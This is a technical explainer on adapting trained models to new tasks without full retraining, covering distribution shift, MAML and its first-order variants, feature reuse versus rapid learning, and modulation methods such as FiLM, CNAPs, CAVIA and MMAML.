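# Fast adaptation of AI models to new tasks and conditions without full retraining

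## What fast adaptation changes, and what it adapts to

Fast adaptation means adjusting a trained machine-learning model to a new task, user or set of conditions within seconds or minutes, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have built such methods for image classifiers, language models and robots. These methods differ greatly, but each starts with a base model, which has already been trained on a large body of data, and uses a small amount of information about the new situation to change what that model does.

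Models need to adapt because they can lose accuracy when conditions change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict whether patches of lymph-node tissue, seen in microscope images of 96 by 96 pixels, contained tumour. The data came from *WILDS*, their collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions. The network was right 93.2% of the time on new patches from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but only 70.3% of the time on patches from another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing scores 50%, and the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing at the new hospital.

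Tumours are the same in both places. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the difference between hospitals to staining, the dyeing of tissue to make it visible, which laboratories do differently. Scanners also differ. Three of the dataset's five hospitals share a scanner type and the other two each have their own, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). The 23-point gap could overstate the effect of changing hospitals, since the two accuracies come from different slides and the new hospital's may be harder. The gap is also noisy, because accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. The obvious alternative to adapting is a single model robust enough to work everywhere, but three training algorithms that aim at this kind of robustness scored between 59.5% and 68.4%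 at the new hospital, all below ordinary training.

### The general form

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and its parameters (or weights) are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often millions or billions of them. Write them together as θ. A loss function ℓ measures how bad the network's output f(x; θ) is when the right answer is y. Training looks for parameters with a low average loss over n labelled examples:

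L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The usual way to find them is gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient, ∇L), moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the average loss over the training data substitutes for the expected loss over the whole population behind the data, which nobody can compute. The substitution works only while new inputs come from that population, and images from the new hospital come from a different one.

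Vuorio, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation*, define a task as a distribution of inputs, P(x), together with a conditional distribution of outputs, P(y | x). On that definition, finding tumours at the old hospital and finding them at the new one are two tasks, though closely related ones. The information that the method receives about the new task is the context, C. It might be ten labelled patches, a thousand unlabelled ones, a written description, a document or the last few seconds of sensor readings. Adaptation then has the general form

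θ′ = U(θ, C)

where θ holds the shared parameters, θ′ the adapted ones, and U is the update procedure. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, use nearly the same expression for the case where C is a batch of unlabelled inputs. Their update procedure has parameters of its own, so training can improve the procedure as well as the model.

U can take very different forms. It can be a few steps of gradient descent on the context, starting from θ, and some methods train θ beforehand so that a few steps are enough. It can be a single pass through a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs changes to the weights, so that θ′ = θ + H(C). Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork that converts a document into a small add-on for a language model in under a second. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages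 and spreads recorded during training, and for these networks U can simply recompute those statistics on the new images, without using gradients.

U can also leave the weights unchanged, so that θ′ = θ. In-context learning does this by placing examples, instructions or a document in a language model's input, ahead of the question. The model then computes p(y | x, C) instead of p(y | x), where C is the added context. The adaptation lasts only while the context remains in the prompt.

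When the context consists of labelled examples, it is called the support set, and the separate examples used to test the adapted model are called the query set. They are kept separate because a network with millions of parameters can memorise five images perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones. When the context is unlabelled, the same examples can be used for both adaptation and testing. Zhang and colleagues adapt to a batch of images and then test on the same batch, which is fair because the adaptation doesn't use the labels.

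Measuring small gains in accuracy requires a large query set. The standard deviation of a measured accuracy is at most √(0.25/n) for n examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that reducing it to one percentage point takes about 2,500 examples. With 100 examples it can be as large as five points, so a two-point gain is little evidence of improvement.

### Four ways that deployment can differ from training

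A distribution shift is any difference between the data or tasks in training and those in deployment. The standard classification comes from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Each textbook kind of shift changes one factor and holds the other fixed. P(y | x) is a distribution, not a fixed rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that this allows for noisy labels and hidden causes. For example, two pathologists can disagree about the same patch.

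**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but leaves P(y | x) the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then tested on cartoons. The shift can reduce accuracy even though the right answers have not changed, because the network fitted the rule only in the region where it had data, and outside that region its output can be almost anything.

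The hospital case looks mostly like this. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the accuracy drops between the five hospitals into a part due to P(x) and a part due to P(y | x), and attributes most of the drop to P(x). The classifiers were linear and used fixed image features, so the split may differ for a full network. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower term, measurement shift, for cases where the instrument has changed but the thing measured has not. The model can then adapt by restoring the features it extracted before, without learning new ones.

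**Label shift** changes the class frequencies, P(y), while each class keeps its appearance, P(x | y). A disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The tumour benchmark rules this out by keeping the classes balanced, which no real hospital does. Label shift does alter the best answer for a given input, as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes explicit: the same cough is likelier to mean influenza in an epidemic. Bayes' rule gives the correction,

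P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · P_new(y) / P_old(y)

so anyone who knows the new frequencies can fix a well-calibrated model's outputs without touching a weight.

**Concept shift** changes the relation between input and answer, P(y | x). For example, diagnostic criteria for mental illness get revised, and the word for a soft drink varies across the United States. Definitions differ slightly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires the inputs to stay fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* allows them to change too. The second paper calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the data the system learned from.

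An **unfamiliar task** is a bigger change because the model must answer a new question. For example, the hospital now wants the tumour's grade, or a model trained to tell digits apart must tell birds apart. The base model may not have an output for the right answer.

Actual deployments mix these. A new hospital can bring a new stain, sicker patients and a different convention for borderline cases all at once.

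### Which context reveals which shift

Unlabelled images from the new hospital are direct evidence about P(x). They can show that the stain or the scanner has changed, and sometimes they are enough to repair the model. Zhang and colleagues raised average accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs from 69.8% to 79.4% by recomputing the normalisation statistics on unlabelled test images.

Unlabelled images generally don't reveal a new labelling rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every cat suddenly counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Because the images themselves don't change, no method that uses only images can detect the swap or adapt to it.

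Class frequencies fall in between. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, and at the new hospital it flags 26% of all patches. If t is the share of tumour patches, then 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.26, so t is 20%. This estimate needs no labels from the new hospital, but it assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same there. If a darker stain raised the flag rate to 26%, the same calculation gives a wrong estimate, and the error can't be detected from the flag rate alone.

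Unlabelled inputs can help a model adapt to a new labelling rule, but only if the inputs and the rule were related in its training data. For example, some people's handwritten "a" looks just like other people's "2". Zhang and colleagues trained a model on many writers to adapt to each one from unlabelled characters. It misread an ambiguous "a" as "2" when given two characters from a new writer, but read it correctly when given fifty, which included clearer examples of both. Average accuracy over 35 new writers was 85.7%, against 80.1% for ordinary training. The paper states that unlabelled inputs don't help if they vary independently of the labelling rule from task to task.

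| Context | Changed inputs | Changed class frequencies | Changed labelling rule | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs | Yes | If each class still looks the same | Only if looks and rule varied together in training | No |
| Labelled examples | Yes | If drawn at random, not a fixed number per class | Yes | Yes |
| Description or document | If it mentions them | If it states them | If it states the rule | Yes, for a model that can follow it |
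| Recent sensor readings | Yes | Seldom relevant | If they include the outcome of each action | No, the goal is not in them |

Labelled examples are the most informative context, but knowing the kind of shift also helps, because it suggests which part of the model to change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, using a small labelled set from the new setting. On the tumour data, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 92.3% when they updated every parameter, and to 95.6% when they updated only the embedding layer, where the image enters the network. On satellite images from other regions and years, updating the embedding layer barely helped (35.5% to 36.0%), and updating the last three blocks worked best (44.9%). These results fit the idea that a new stain disturbs the early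 processing of pixels, while buildings in another region differ in shape and spacing, which later layers handle. However, the researchers chose their settings and stopping points using further labelled data from the new setting, which a hospital that needs to adapt quickly may not have.

### Costs, and three baselines

Besides accuracy, adaptation methods differ in what they require, from whom, and when. A hypernetwork is quick for the user, but someone must first train it on a great many tasks. Gradient steps at deployment need less preparation but take longer for each new task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, found that going from 1 step to 20 in one such method raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% and running time from 1,546 to 23,943 seconds. Labeling data takes experts' time. The original training data can also be unavailable. Eastwood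 and colleagues point out that privacy rules may stop a developer from sending patients' images to the next hospital along with the model.

Three simple options serve as baselines for everything that follows.

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on all the model's parameters. It needs labelled examples of the new task, enough memory to train the whole model, and a separate copy of the weights for every task. With little data, it can do worse than methods that need less memory or compute, although it is often treated as the upper limit on their performance. On the tumour data, updating all the parameters scored three points below updating a single layer, probably because the extra freedom let the network overfit and lose some of what it had already learned.

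In-context learning needs no training and no extra stored weights, and a user can switch tasks by typing. But the model must process the whole context again for each question or keep it in memory until the questions end. In a test by Charakorn and colleagues, a small language model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory to answer a question about an input of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with less than 50 MB once the hypernetwork had moved the content into the weights. The input was also far longer than the 8,000 tokens the model could handle, and its accuracy fell sharply beyond that limit. In-context learning is not an available baseline for a tissue classifier whose only input is one image.

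The unadapted base model is the most important comparison for safety, and including it takes no extra work. Charakorn and colleagues call the model without its context a lower bound, which is reasonable for questions about a document that the model has never processed. On other tasks, an adapted model can do worse than the one it started from. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP. The unadapted model scored 25.5% on corrupted images, and two of the methods lowered that to about 4%.

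## Learning an initialisation that adapts in a few steps

A network with random weights learns almost nothing from a few gradient steps on five labelled images, and thousands of steps only make it memorise them. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which keeps gradient descent as the update procedure and learns a shared initialisation θ from which one or a few steps on a small support set produce a good model for a new task. MAML works with any model that gradient descent can train, and it adds no parameters.

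### The inner and outer loops

MAML needs a supply of training tasks that resemble the tasks expected in deployment. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks, and for each task i draw a support set and a query set.
2. Starting from θ, take a gradient step on the support loss Sᵢ, which gives θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Sᵢ(θ). Further steps work the same way.
3. Compute the query loss of the adapted model, Qᵢ(θᵢ′).
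4. Add up the query losses and move the initialisation so as to lower the sum: θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ Qᵢ(θᵢ′).

The inner loop is step 2, and the outer loop is the whole cycle. Each new round discards the adapted parameters and starts from the updated θ. Only step 2 runs in deployment.

The gradient in step 4 is the unusual part. The query loss depends on θᵢ′, and θᵢ′ depends on θ, so the computer has to differentiate through the inner step. By the chain rule,

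∇_θ Qᵢ(θᵢ′) = (I − α∇²Sᵢ(θ)) ∇Qᵢ(θᵢ′)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²Sᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. The Hessian appears because moving the starting point also changes the gradient there, and so changes the step that follows. With several inner steps there is one such factor per step, and the computer has to store the intermediate results of all of them.

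First-order MAML avoids this computation by omitting the bracketed term. It still computes the query gradient at the adapted parameters, but applies it to θ as though the inner step added a constant to θ.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and has to be adapted to two tasks, with losses θ²/2 and 4(θ − 1)²/2, which are lowest at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The second loss curves four times as steeply, so with an inner step size of 0.2, one step covers 80% of the distance to the optimum on the second task (the fast task) but only 20% on the first (the slow task). For simplicity, the support and query losses are the same.

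Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses with no adaptation. The steeper loss dominates, and the result is θ = 0.8. MAML minimises the sum after one step, which is

(0.8θ)²/2 + 4(0.2(θ − 1))²/2 = 0.32θ² + 0.08(θ − 1)²

and this is lowest at θ = 0.2. First-order MAML adds up the gradients at the two adapted points, 0.8θ + 0.8(θ − 1), and stops where the total is zero, at θ = 0.5.

| Training | Weight of slow task | Weight of fast task | Starting point | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
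|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

Joint training, first-order MAML and MAML each learn a starting point that is a weighted average of 0 and 1. A task with curvature ρ has weight ρ in joint training, ρ(1 − αρ) in first-order MAML and ρ(1 − αρ)² in MAML. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derived the weights for joint training and MAML in linear regression with ample data.

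The factor 1 − αρ is the share of the distance that remains after the step. It appears twice in the weight MAML gives a task, once because the remaining error is smaller and once because moving the starting point has less effect on where the step ends. Tasks that adapt quickly therefore get less weight, because the inner loop can solve them from almost any starting point. With a step size of 0.25, one step would solve the fast task exactly, so its weight would be zero and MAML would start at 0. With few support examples, the inner step is noisy, and the formula of Collins and colleagues restores some of the fast task's weight.

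The table also shows that before the adaptation step, MAML's initialisation has more than three times the loss of the one from joint training. An initialisation trained for adaptation can therefore perform poorly when used without being adapted.

MAML's advantage over joint training depends on where the tasks' solutions lie. Collins and colleagues analysed a mixture of many slow and many fast tasks and measured excess loss, which is how far the loss after adaptation exceeds the best achievable on each task. When the two groups differ enough in speed and the support sets are large, joint training's excess loss is about 1 + R²/r times MAML's, where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups' solutions and r is the variance of the slow tasks' solutions. The advantage shrinks when the slow tasks' solutions are widely scattered, because no single starting point is close to all of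 them. This is one motive for the task-aware variants in the next section.

They then tried image classification. Hard tasks had 20 classes with one labelled image each, and easy tasks had two classes with ten each. When meta-training included equal numbers of both, MAML scored 17.9% on new hard tasks, compared with 8.6% for joint training and 5% for guessing. On new easy tasks, MAML scored 84.3% and joint training 76.5%. When hard tasks made up only 1% of meta-training, MAML scored 11.8% on them and joint training 8.2%. So a developer who wants MAML to help with hard tasks has to include enough of them in meta-training.

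### The early experiments

Finn and colleagues began with sine waves, where each task was a wave with its own amplitude, between 0.1 and 5.0, and phase, between 0 and π. Given a few points on the wave, the network had to predict the rest for inputs between −5 and 5. It had two hidden layers of 40 units, and meta-training used one inner step of size 0.01 on ten points. For comparison, they trained another network on all the waves together, then fine-tuned it on the new points with a tuned step size.

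Given five points from a new wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten. The jointly trained network had errors of 2.41 and 2.19. Always predicting zero would give an average error of about 4.25, so the jointly trained network had learned something, but not much. The right output for nearly every input differs from wave to wave, and a network trained on all the waves tends toward their average. The MAML network could predict the correct wave in one half of the range when all its points lay in the other half. It also kept improving after the first step, although meta-training had optimised for only one step.

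Finn and colleagues also trained 500 networks on one wave each and averaged their weights. The best version of that average still had an error of 2.71 after ten steps of fine-tuning on five points. The comparison is weak because networks trained separately can store the same function in different units, in which case averaging their weights does not preserve it.

The test waves came from the same family as the training waves. The experiment shows that an initialisation can store what a set of tasks has in common when the tasks are very similar.

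In one test, a simulated robot had to run either forward or backward and work out which from its rewards. The MAML policy's average return rose from −51 before adaptation to 293 after one gradient step on 20 trial runs. No single behaviour earns much reward in both directions, so the initialisation is useful only as a starting point for adaptation.

The image results were less dramatic. On MiniImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, models are usually tested on five classes that were absent from training. With one labelled image per class, MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, 41.1% for copying the label of the most similar image, and 20% for guessing. With five labelled images per class, MAML reached 63.1%.

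### What the first-order shortcut loses

On the one-image test, first-order MAML scored 48.1%, which is 0.6 points below full MAML and well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points. It also made the network computations roughly 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero. The small inner step size of 0.01 would also help, because the neglected term is proportional to it.

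The shortcut can fail badly elsewhere. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (Chayti and Jaggi, 2024) compared methods on MNIST-1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional digit patterns, with three classes and five examples of each. First-order MAML stayed below 55% accuracy throughout training, while MAML reached about 95%. The paper proposes a replacement for both, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But the underlying bias is real, and longer training doesn't remove it, as in the two-task example, where first-order MAML stays at 0.5.

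The replacement estimates the full gradient without second derivatives. It solves the inner problem twice, adding a small amount of the query loss the second time, and the difference between the two solutions gives the direction to move θ. Chayti and Jaggi report accuracy close to MAML's on MNIST-1D, using 25 MB of memory instead of more than 40 MB. The memory saving grows with network width.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) introduced *Reptile*, which is simpler still. It takes several gradient steps on one task, then moves the initialisation part of the way toward the result: θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ). It needs no separate query set. On the two-task example, Reptile with one inner step is the same as joint training and settles at 0.8. With five steps it settles at about 0.6, and with more it approaches 0.5, so unlike MAML it never favours the slow task.

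### Reusable features or fast learning

Finn and colleagues offered two explanations for why so few steps are enough. The network might already compute features that suit many tasks, so adapting the last layer is nearly sufficient. Or the initial parameters might have values at which small changes throughout the network have large, useful effects.

Raghu et al. (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested these accounts by treating the network's last layer (the head) separately from the earlier layers (the body). The head has to change in any case because class numbering is arbitrary, so output 1 may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The researchers trained networks with MAML and then blocked the inner loop from changing the body. They also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Body layers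 scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

This led them to ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the head during both meta-training and deployment. Another variant, NIL, removes the head after training and classifies a new image by how closely its features match those of the labelled images. The table gives their MiniImageNet accuracies with five classes.

| Method | One image per class | Five images per class |
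|---|---|---|
| MAML | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML, body frozen after training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL, features from ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| NIL, features from an ordinary classifier | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| NIL, features from joint training on the tasks | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| NIL, features from an untrained network | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Raghu and colleagues concluded that feature reuse explains most of MAML's success, and the table supports this for these benchmarks. Freezing the body lowers accuracy by about two points with five images per class, which is more than the variation between training runs, but the network keeps 95% of its advantage over guessing. ANIL also trained 1.7 times as fast as MAML and adapted 4.1 times as fast. On three simulated control tasks, its average returns were similar to or better than MAML's.

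The lower rows suggest that meta-training produces better features than ordinary classification does, but this conclusion is less secure. Raghu and colleagues themselves cite a reimplementation by Chen and colleagues (2019) in which a simple baseline scored 48.2% with one image per class and MAML scored 46.5%. Collins and colleagues list several other studies in which ordinary classifiers, trained without an inner loop, produced features as good as MAML's.

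BOIL does the opposite of ANIL, freezing the head in the inner loop and adapting only the body. Since the head is the same for every task, the body has to move each new class's features to where the head will classify them correctly. *Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Oh and colleagues, who devised BOIL, found that it beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. A later section covers this kind of test.

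The two sets of results are compatible. The ANIL results show that the body needn't adapt when new classes resemble the training classes, because the learned features still fit. The BOIL results show that a network can learn to adapt its body quickly if meta-training forces it to, and that this helps when the old features fit less well. Raghu and colleagues measured what MAML does by default on familiar kinds of images.

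That default has two proposed explanations, one of which is the network's architecture. Batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals in many image networks, also shrinks the effective learning rate of the layer before it. *Studying BatchNorm Learning Rate Decay on Meta-Learning Inner-Loop Adaptation* reports that the middle layers change more during adaptation once this effect is counteracted. Some of the body's lack of change may therefore come from the network design rather than from MAML.

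Chijiwa and colleagues give the other reason, which is mathematical. When MAML has converged, its outer gradient is close to zero. If the inner step is small, the outer gradient is almost the same as the ordinary gradient at θ, so that must also be close to zero, and the inner loop barely changes θ. But the argument requires the gradient to be close to zero on each task separately, and convergence only makes the sum over tasks close to zero. In the two-task example, MAML converges at θ = 0.2, where the gradients of the two losses are 0.2 and −3.2. The argument does apply when one body suits every task, but in that case the features were already reusable.

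Feature reuse can't be the only way a learned initialisation helps. The two-task model has one parameter and no features, yet MAML's loss after adaptation is less than a third of joint training's. Collins and colleagues make the same point with linear regression, where the whole gain comes from starting nearer the solutions that are slow to reach.

### Where researchers still use learned initialisations

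*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) calls MAML and Reptile the most popular current methods of meta-learning from a few examples. This claim doesn't cover other ways of adapting a model. Recent uses of these methods are mostly in specialised fields with many small, related datasets. *Few-Shot Prediction for Pulsar Noise with Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2026), for instance, meta-trains a small sequence model on several radio frequencies so that it can adapt to a new frequency with little data. Meta-learned initialisations are also used in language models that train on their own input, which a later section describes.

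Meta-learning suits medical imaging because an expert has to label every scan. *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) uses MAML to outline the thin wall of a heart chamber from a few labelled scans. The inner loop of meta-training adapts only some parameters and leaves the feature layers to the outer loop, much as in ANIL, because this is more stable with little data. The method keeps the second-order term, on the grounds that precise boundaries justify the added computational load, and reduces that load by using a single inner step and cutting the scans into small blocks.

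The clearest recent measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) trained a shared initialisation with first-order MAML on six goals and tested it on three others. With 100 trial runs for adaptation, the average return was 1.52, compared with 0.25 for agents trained from scratch. Much of that advantage existed before any adaptation, since an agent starting from scratch needed roughly 2,000 runs to match the unadapted initialisation. One gradient step estimated from 200 runs raised the return to 1.94, but a step estimated from 20 runs was too noisy to help.

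A real robot may be limited to twenty runs, and each further gradient step requires new runs with the updated policy. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) cites this repeated data collection as a weakness of MAML, especially where outcomes are partly random. Its alternative computes the parameter changes from a written description of the task, so adaptation requires no trial runs or gradient steps.

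## Modulating the shared initialisation for each task

When tasks fall into very different groups, such as reading handwritten characters and telling aircraft apart, a single initialisation may not suit them all. Vuorio and colleagues point out that training a separate MAML model for each group requires knowing which group a new task belongs to, and that what one model learns can't help the others. The alternative is to keep one shared set of parameters and adjust it to each task by modulation, which scales and shifts the network's internal signals.

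### Scaling and shifting activations

An activation is the number h that one unit of a network outputs for a given input. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced feature-wise linear modulation, which replaces h with

FiLM(h) = γh + β

where γ and β depend on the context. Units in an image network produce feature maps, which are grids that record where a pattern occurs in the image. FiLM uses one γ and one β for a whole map, so larger images don't need more of them.

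Suppose a unit outputs −1, 0.5 and 2 for three images, and the network then sets negative values to zero, as many networks do.

| γ | β | After modulation | After zeroing negatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 2 | 0, 0.5, 2 | None |
| 3 | 0 | −3, 1.5, 6 | 0, 1.5, 6 | Amplifies the unit |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Switches it off |
| 2 | −3 | −5, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Lets only the strongest response through |
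| −1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −2 | 1, 0, 0 | Reverses which images it responds to |

FiLM modulation is equivalent to multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same number, γ, and changing its bias. If the unit computes h = w·x + b from its inputs x, then γh + β = (γw)·x + (γb + β). A layer with 256 inputs and 256 units has 65,536 weights, but FiLM adjusts the layer with only 512 numbers, so it is less able to overfit a handful of examples. However, γ and β can't make a unit detect a pattern its weights don't already pick up, although later layers can combine the rescaled units in new ways.

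Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on questions about pictures of simple solid shapes, such as how many cylinders are purple. One network converted the question into γ and β, which modulated a second network that processed the picture. Accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier method without extra supervision and 92.6% for people. The values of γ ran from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, so FiLM switched many feature maps off. Modulating only the first of the picture network's four blocks still gave 97.3% on validation questions. With no modulation, the picture network had no access to the question, and accuracy was 21.4%.

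Perez and colleagues note that a network that outputs γ and β is a kind of hypernetwork. Recent hypernetworks for language models output LoRA weights instead, which a later section covers. For the few-example tasks in the previous section, CNAPs computes γ and β in a single pass over the support set, while CAVIA learns them through gradient steps. MMAML also computes them in a single pass, but then takes gradient steps on the other weights.

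### CNAPs: one pass over the support set

Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, built an image classifier that adapts without any gradient steps. Its base model is an 18-layer network, which they trained on 712 classes of photographs and then froze. For a new task, CNAPs works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each support image into a vector and averages the vectors, so it accepts any number of images in any order.
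2. Small networks convert this average into γ and β for every convolutional layer. They also receive a summary of the support images as they leave the previous, already modulated block.
3. The modulated base model extracts features from the support images, and another small network turns each class's features into that class's weights in the final layer.

The γ and β values make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters. Meta-training changes only the encoder and the small networks. When Requeima and colleagues tried to train the base model at the same time, most runs diverged. The better of the two set-ups that trained successfully scored 48.3% on bird species, compared with 76.7% when the base model was fixed. They suggest that modulation becomes redundant when the base model is free to fit all the training tasks.

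The networks that produce γ and β receive the support images but not their labels. If one task is to sort a set of bird photographs by species and another is to sort the same photographs by colour, CNAPs modulates the base model identically for both, and only the final layer differs.

The main test was Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that draws tasks with varying numbers of classes and examples from ten image collections. Eight of these collections were also used for meta-training, but with different classes from those in the test. The first column below gives the average accuracy across these eight, which include the handwritten characters. The other two collections, traffic signs and everyday scenes, were not used in meta-training.

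| Method | Eight familiar collections | Handwritten characters | Traffic signs | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | 41.8% | 68.1% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 61.9% | 85.6% | 53.1% | 27.7% |
| Proto-MAML, a MAML variant | 68.9% | 86.3% | 46.4% | 35.1% |
| CNAPs without modulation | 57.3% | 55.5% | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| CNAPs | 75.2% | 89.7% | 48.4% | 39.7% |

The last two rows differ only in the modulation, so they give the cleanest comparison. Modulation added 18 points on average and 34 on handwritten characters, which look nothing like the photographs used to train the base model. It added only two on traffic signs, where plain fine-tuning did better. The first three rows come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and Requeima and colleagues warn that their division of some collections into training and test classes may differ from that paper's.

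CNAPs was also faster than learning γ and β by gradient descent. On five-class tasks from four unfamiliar collections, with 1 to 25 images per class, a full run of the experiment took 1,274 seconds with CNAPs and 7,214 seconds with 25 steps of gradient descent. CNAPs was more accurate with few images, and gradient descent caught up when there were many. This isn't a comparison with MAML, whose steps update the whole network. Gradient descent also used one fixed learning rate, so a better-tuned optimiser might have needed fewer steps.

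Later work suggests that the generated final layer in CNAPs was unnecessary. Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, kept the modulation but assigned each query image to the nearest class average, using a distance that accounts for how widely each class's features spread in each direction. This removed 788,485 trained parameters, and they report up to 6.1% better accuracy than CNAPs.

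Modulation doesn't need a support set if a single input contains enough information about its source. In *Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation*, Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to recognise which source an image came from, and used its internal signals to set γ and β. In a small trial, they trained on digits they had flipped, colour-inverted, blurred or rotated, then tested on normal digits. The modulated classifier was more accurate than both an ordinary one and one trained to ignore the source.

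### CAVIA: gradient steps on a context vector

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, kept MAML's two loops but let the inner loop change only a short context vector φ. Every task starts from φ = 0. The inner step is

φ′ = −α ∇_φ S(φ, θ), with the gradient taken at φ = 0

where S is the support loss. A trained layer then converts φ′ into γ and β. The outer loop updates θ, which holds all the other weights, so that the query loss after this step is low. As in MAML, the computer has to differentiate through the inner step during meta-training. In deployment θ stays fixed.

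Starting φ at zero doesn't limit the method, because the bias of the layer that receives φ can have the same effect as any other starting value. It also makes the method less sensitive to the inner learning rate α, because the outer loop shrinks the weights that connect φ to the rest of the network if α is too large. On sine waves, CAVIA worked with learning rates between 0.000001 and 10, while MAML worked only in a narrow range.

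The sine-wave test also shows how small φ can be. Given ten points from a new wave, CAVIA had a mean squared error of 0.84 with one context number, 0.21 with two, and 0.19 with fifty. MAML adapted about 1,600 parameters, and its error was 0.33, or 0.23 with extra inputs of its own. The waves differed only in amplitude and phase, so about two numbers are enough to describe each one. For this test, Zintgraf and colleagues fed φ into the network alongside the ordinary input, which shifts the activations without scaling them, so the result is better evidence for short task descriptions than for FiLM.

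For MiniImageNet, Zintgraf and colleagues used FiLM with 100 context parameters and one modulated layer. With 32 filters per layer, the network size Finn and colleagues had used for MAML, CAVIA scored 47.2% with one image per class and 59.1% with five. They quote 48.1% and 63.2% for MAML. They describe CAVIA's shortfall as within the confidence intervals, which is true with one image but not with five, where adapting so few parameters lowered accuracy by about four points.

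CAVIA improved as the network grew, reaching 51.8% and 65.9% with 512 filters per layer. MAML got worse with a larger network, falling to 44.7% and 61.9% with 64 filters. This fits the idea that MAML overfits when it updates many weights on a few images. But the researchers left MAML's other settings unchanged and report no MAML result at 512 filters, so part of the difference could come from tuning.

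### MMAML: modulation, then gradient steps

CNAPs is limited to what its networks learned to output, and CAVIA starts every task from the same point. Vuorio and colleagues combined the two approaches in MMAML (multimodal MAML), where "multimodal" means that the tasks fall into separate groups. For each task in a meta-training batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. An encoder converts the support set into a task vector v.
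2. Further small networks convert v into γ and β for each layer of the main network.
3. The modulated network takes gradient steps on the support loss. These change the shared weights θ, while γ and β stay fixed.
4. The adapted network processes the query set, and the query loss updates θ, the encoder and the networks that produce γ and β.

θ returns to its shared value for each new task, as in MAML. Training does not require group labels. The encoder learns to distinguish the groups because doing so lowers the query loss.

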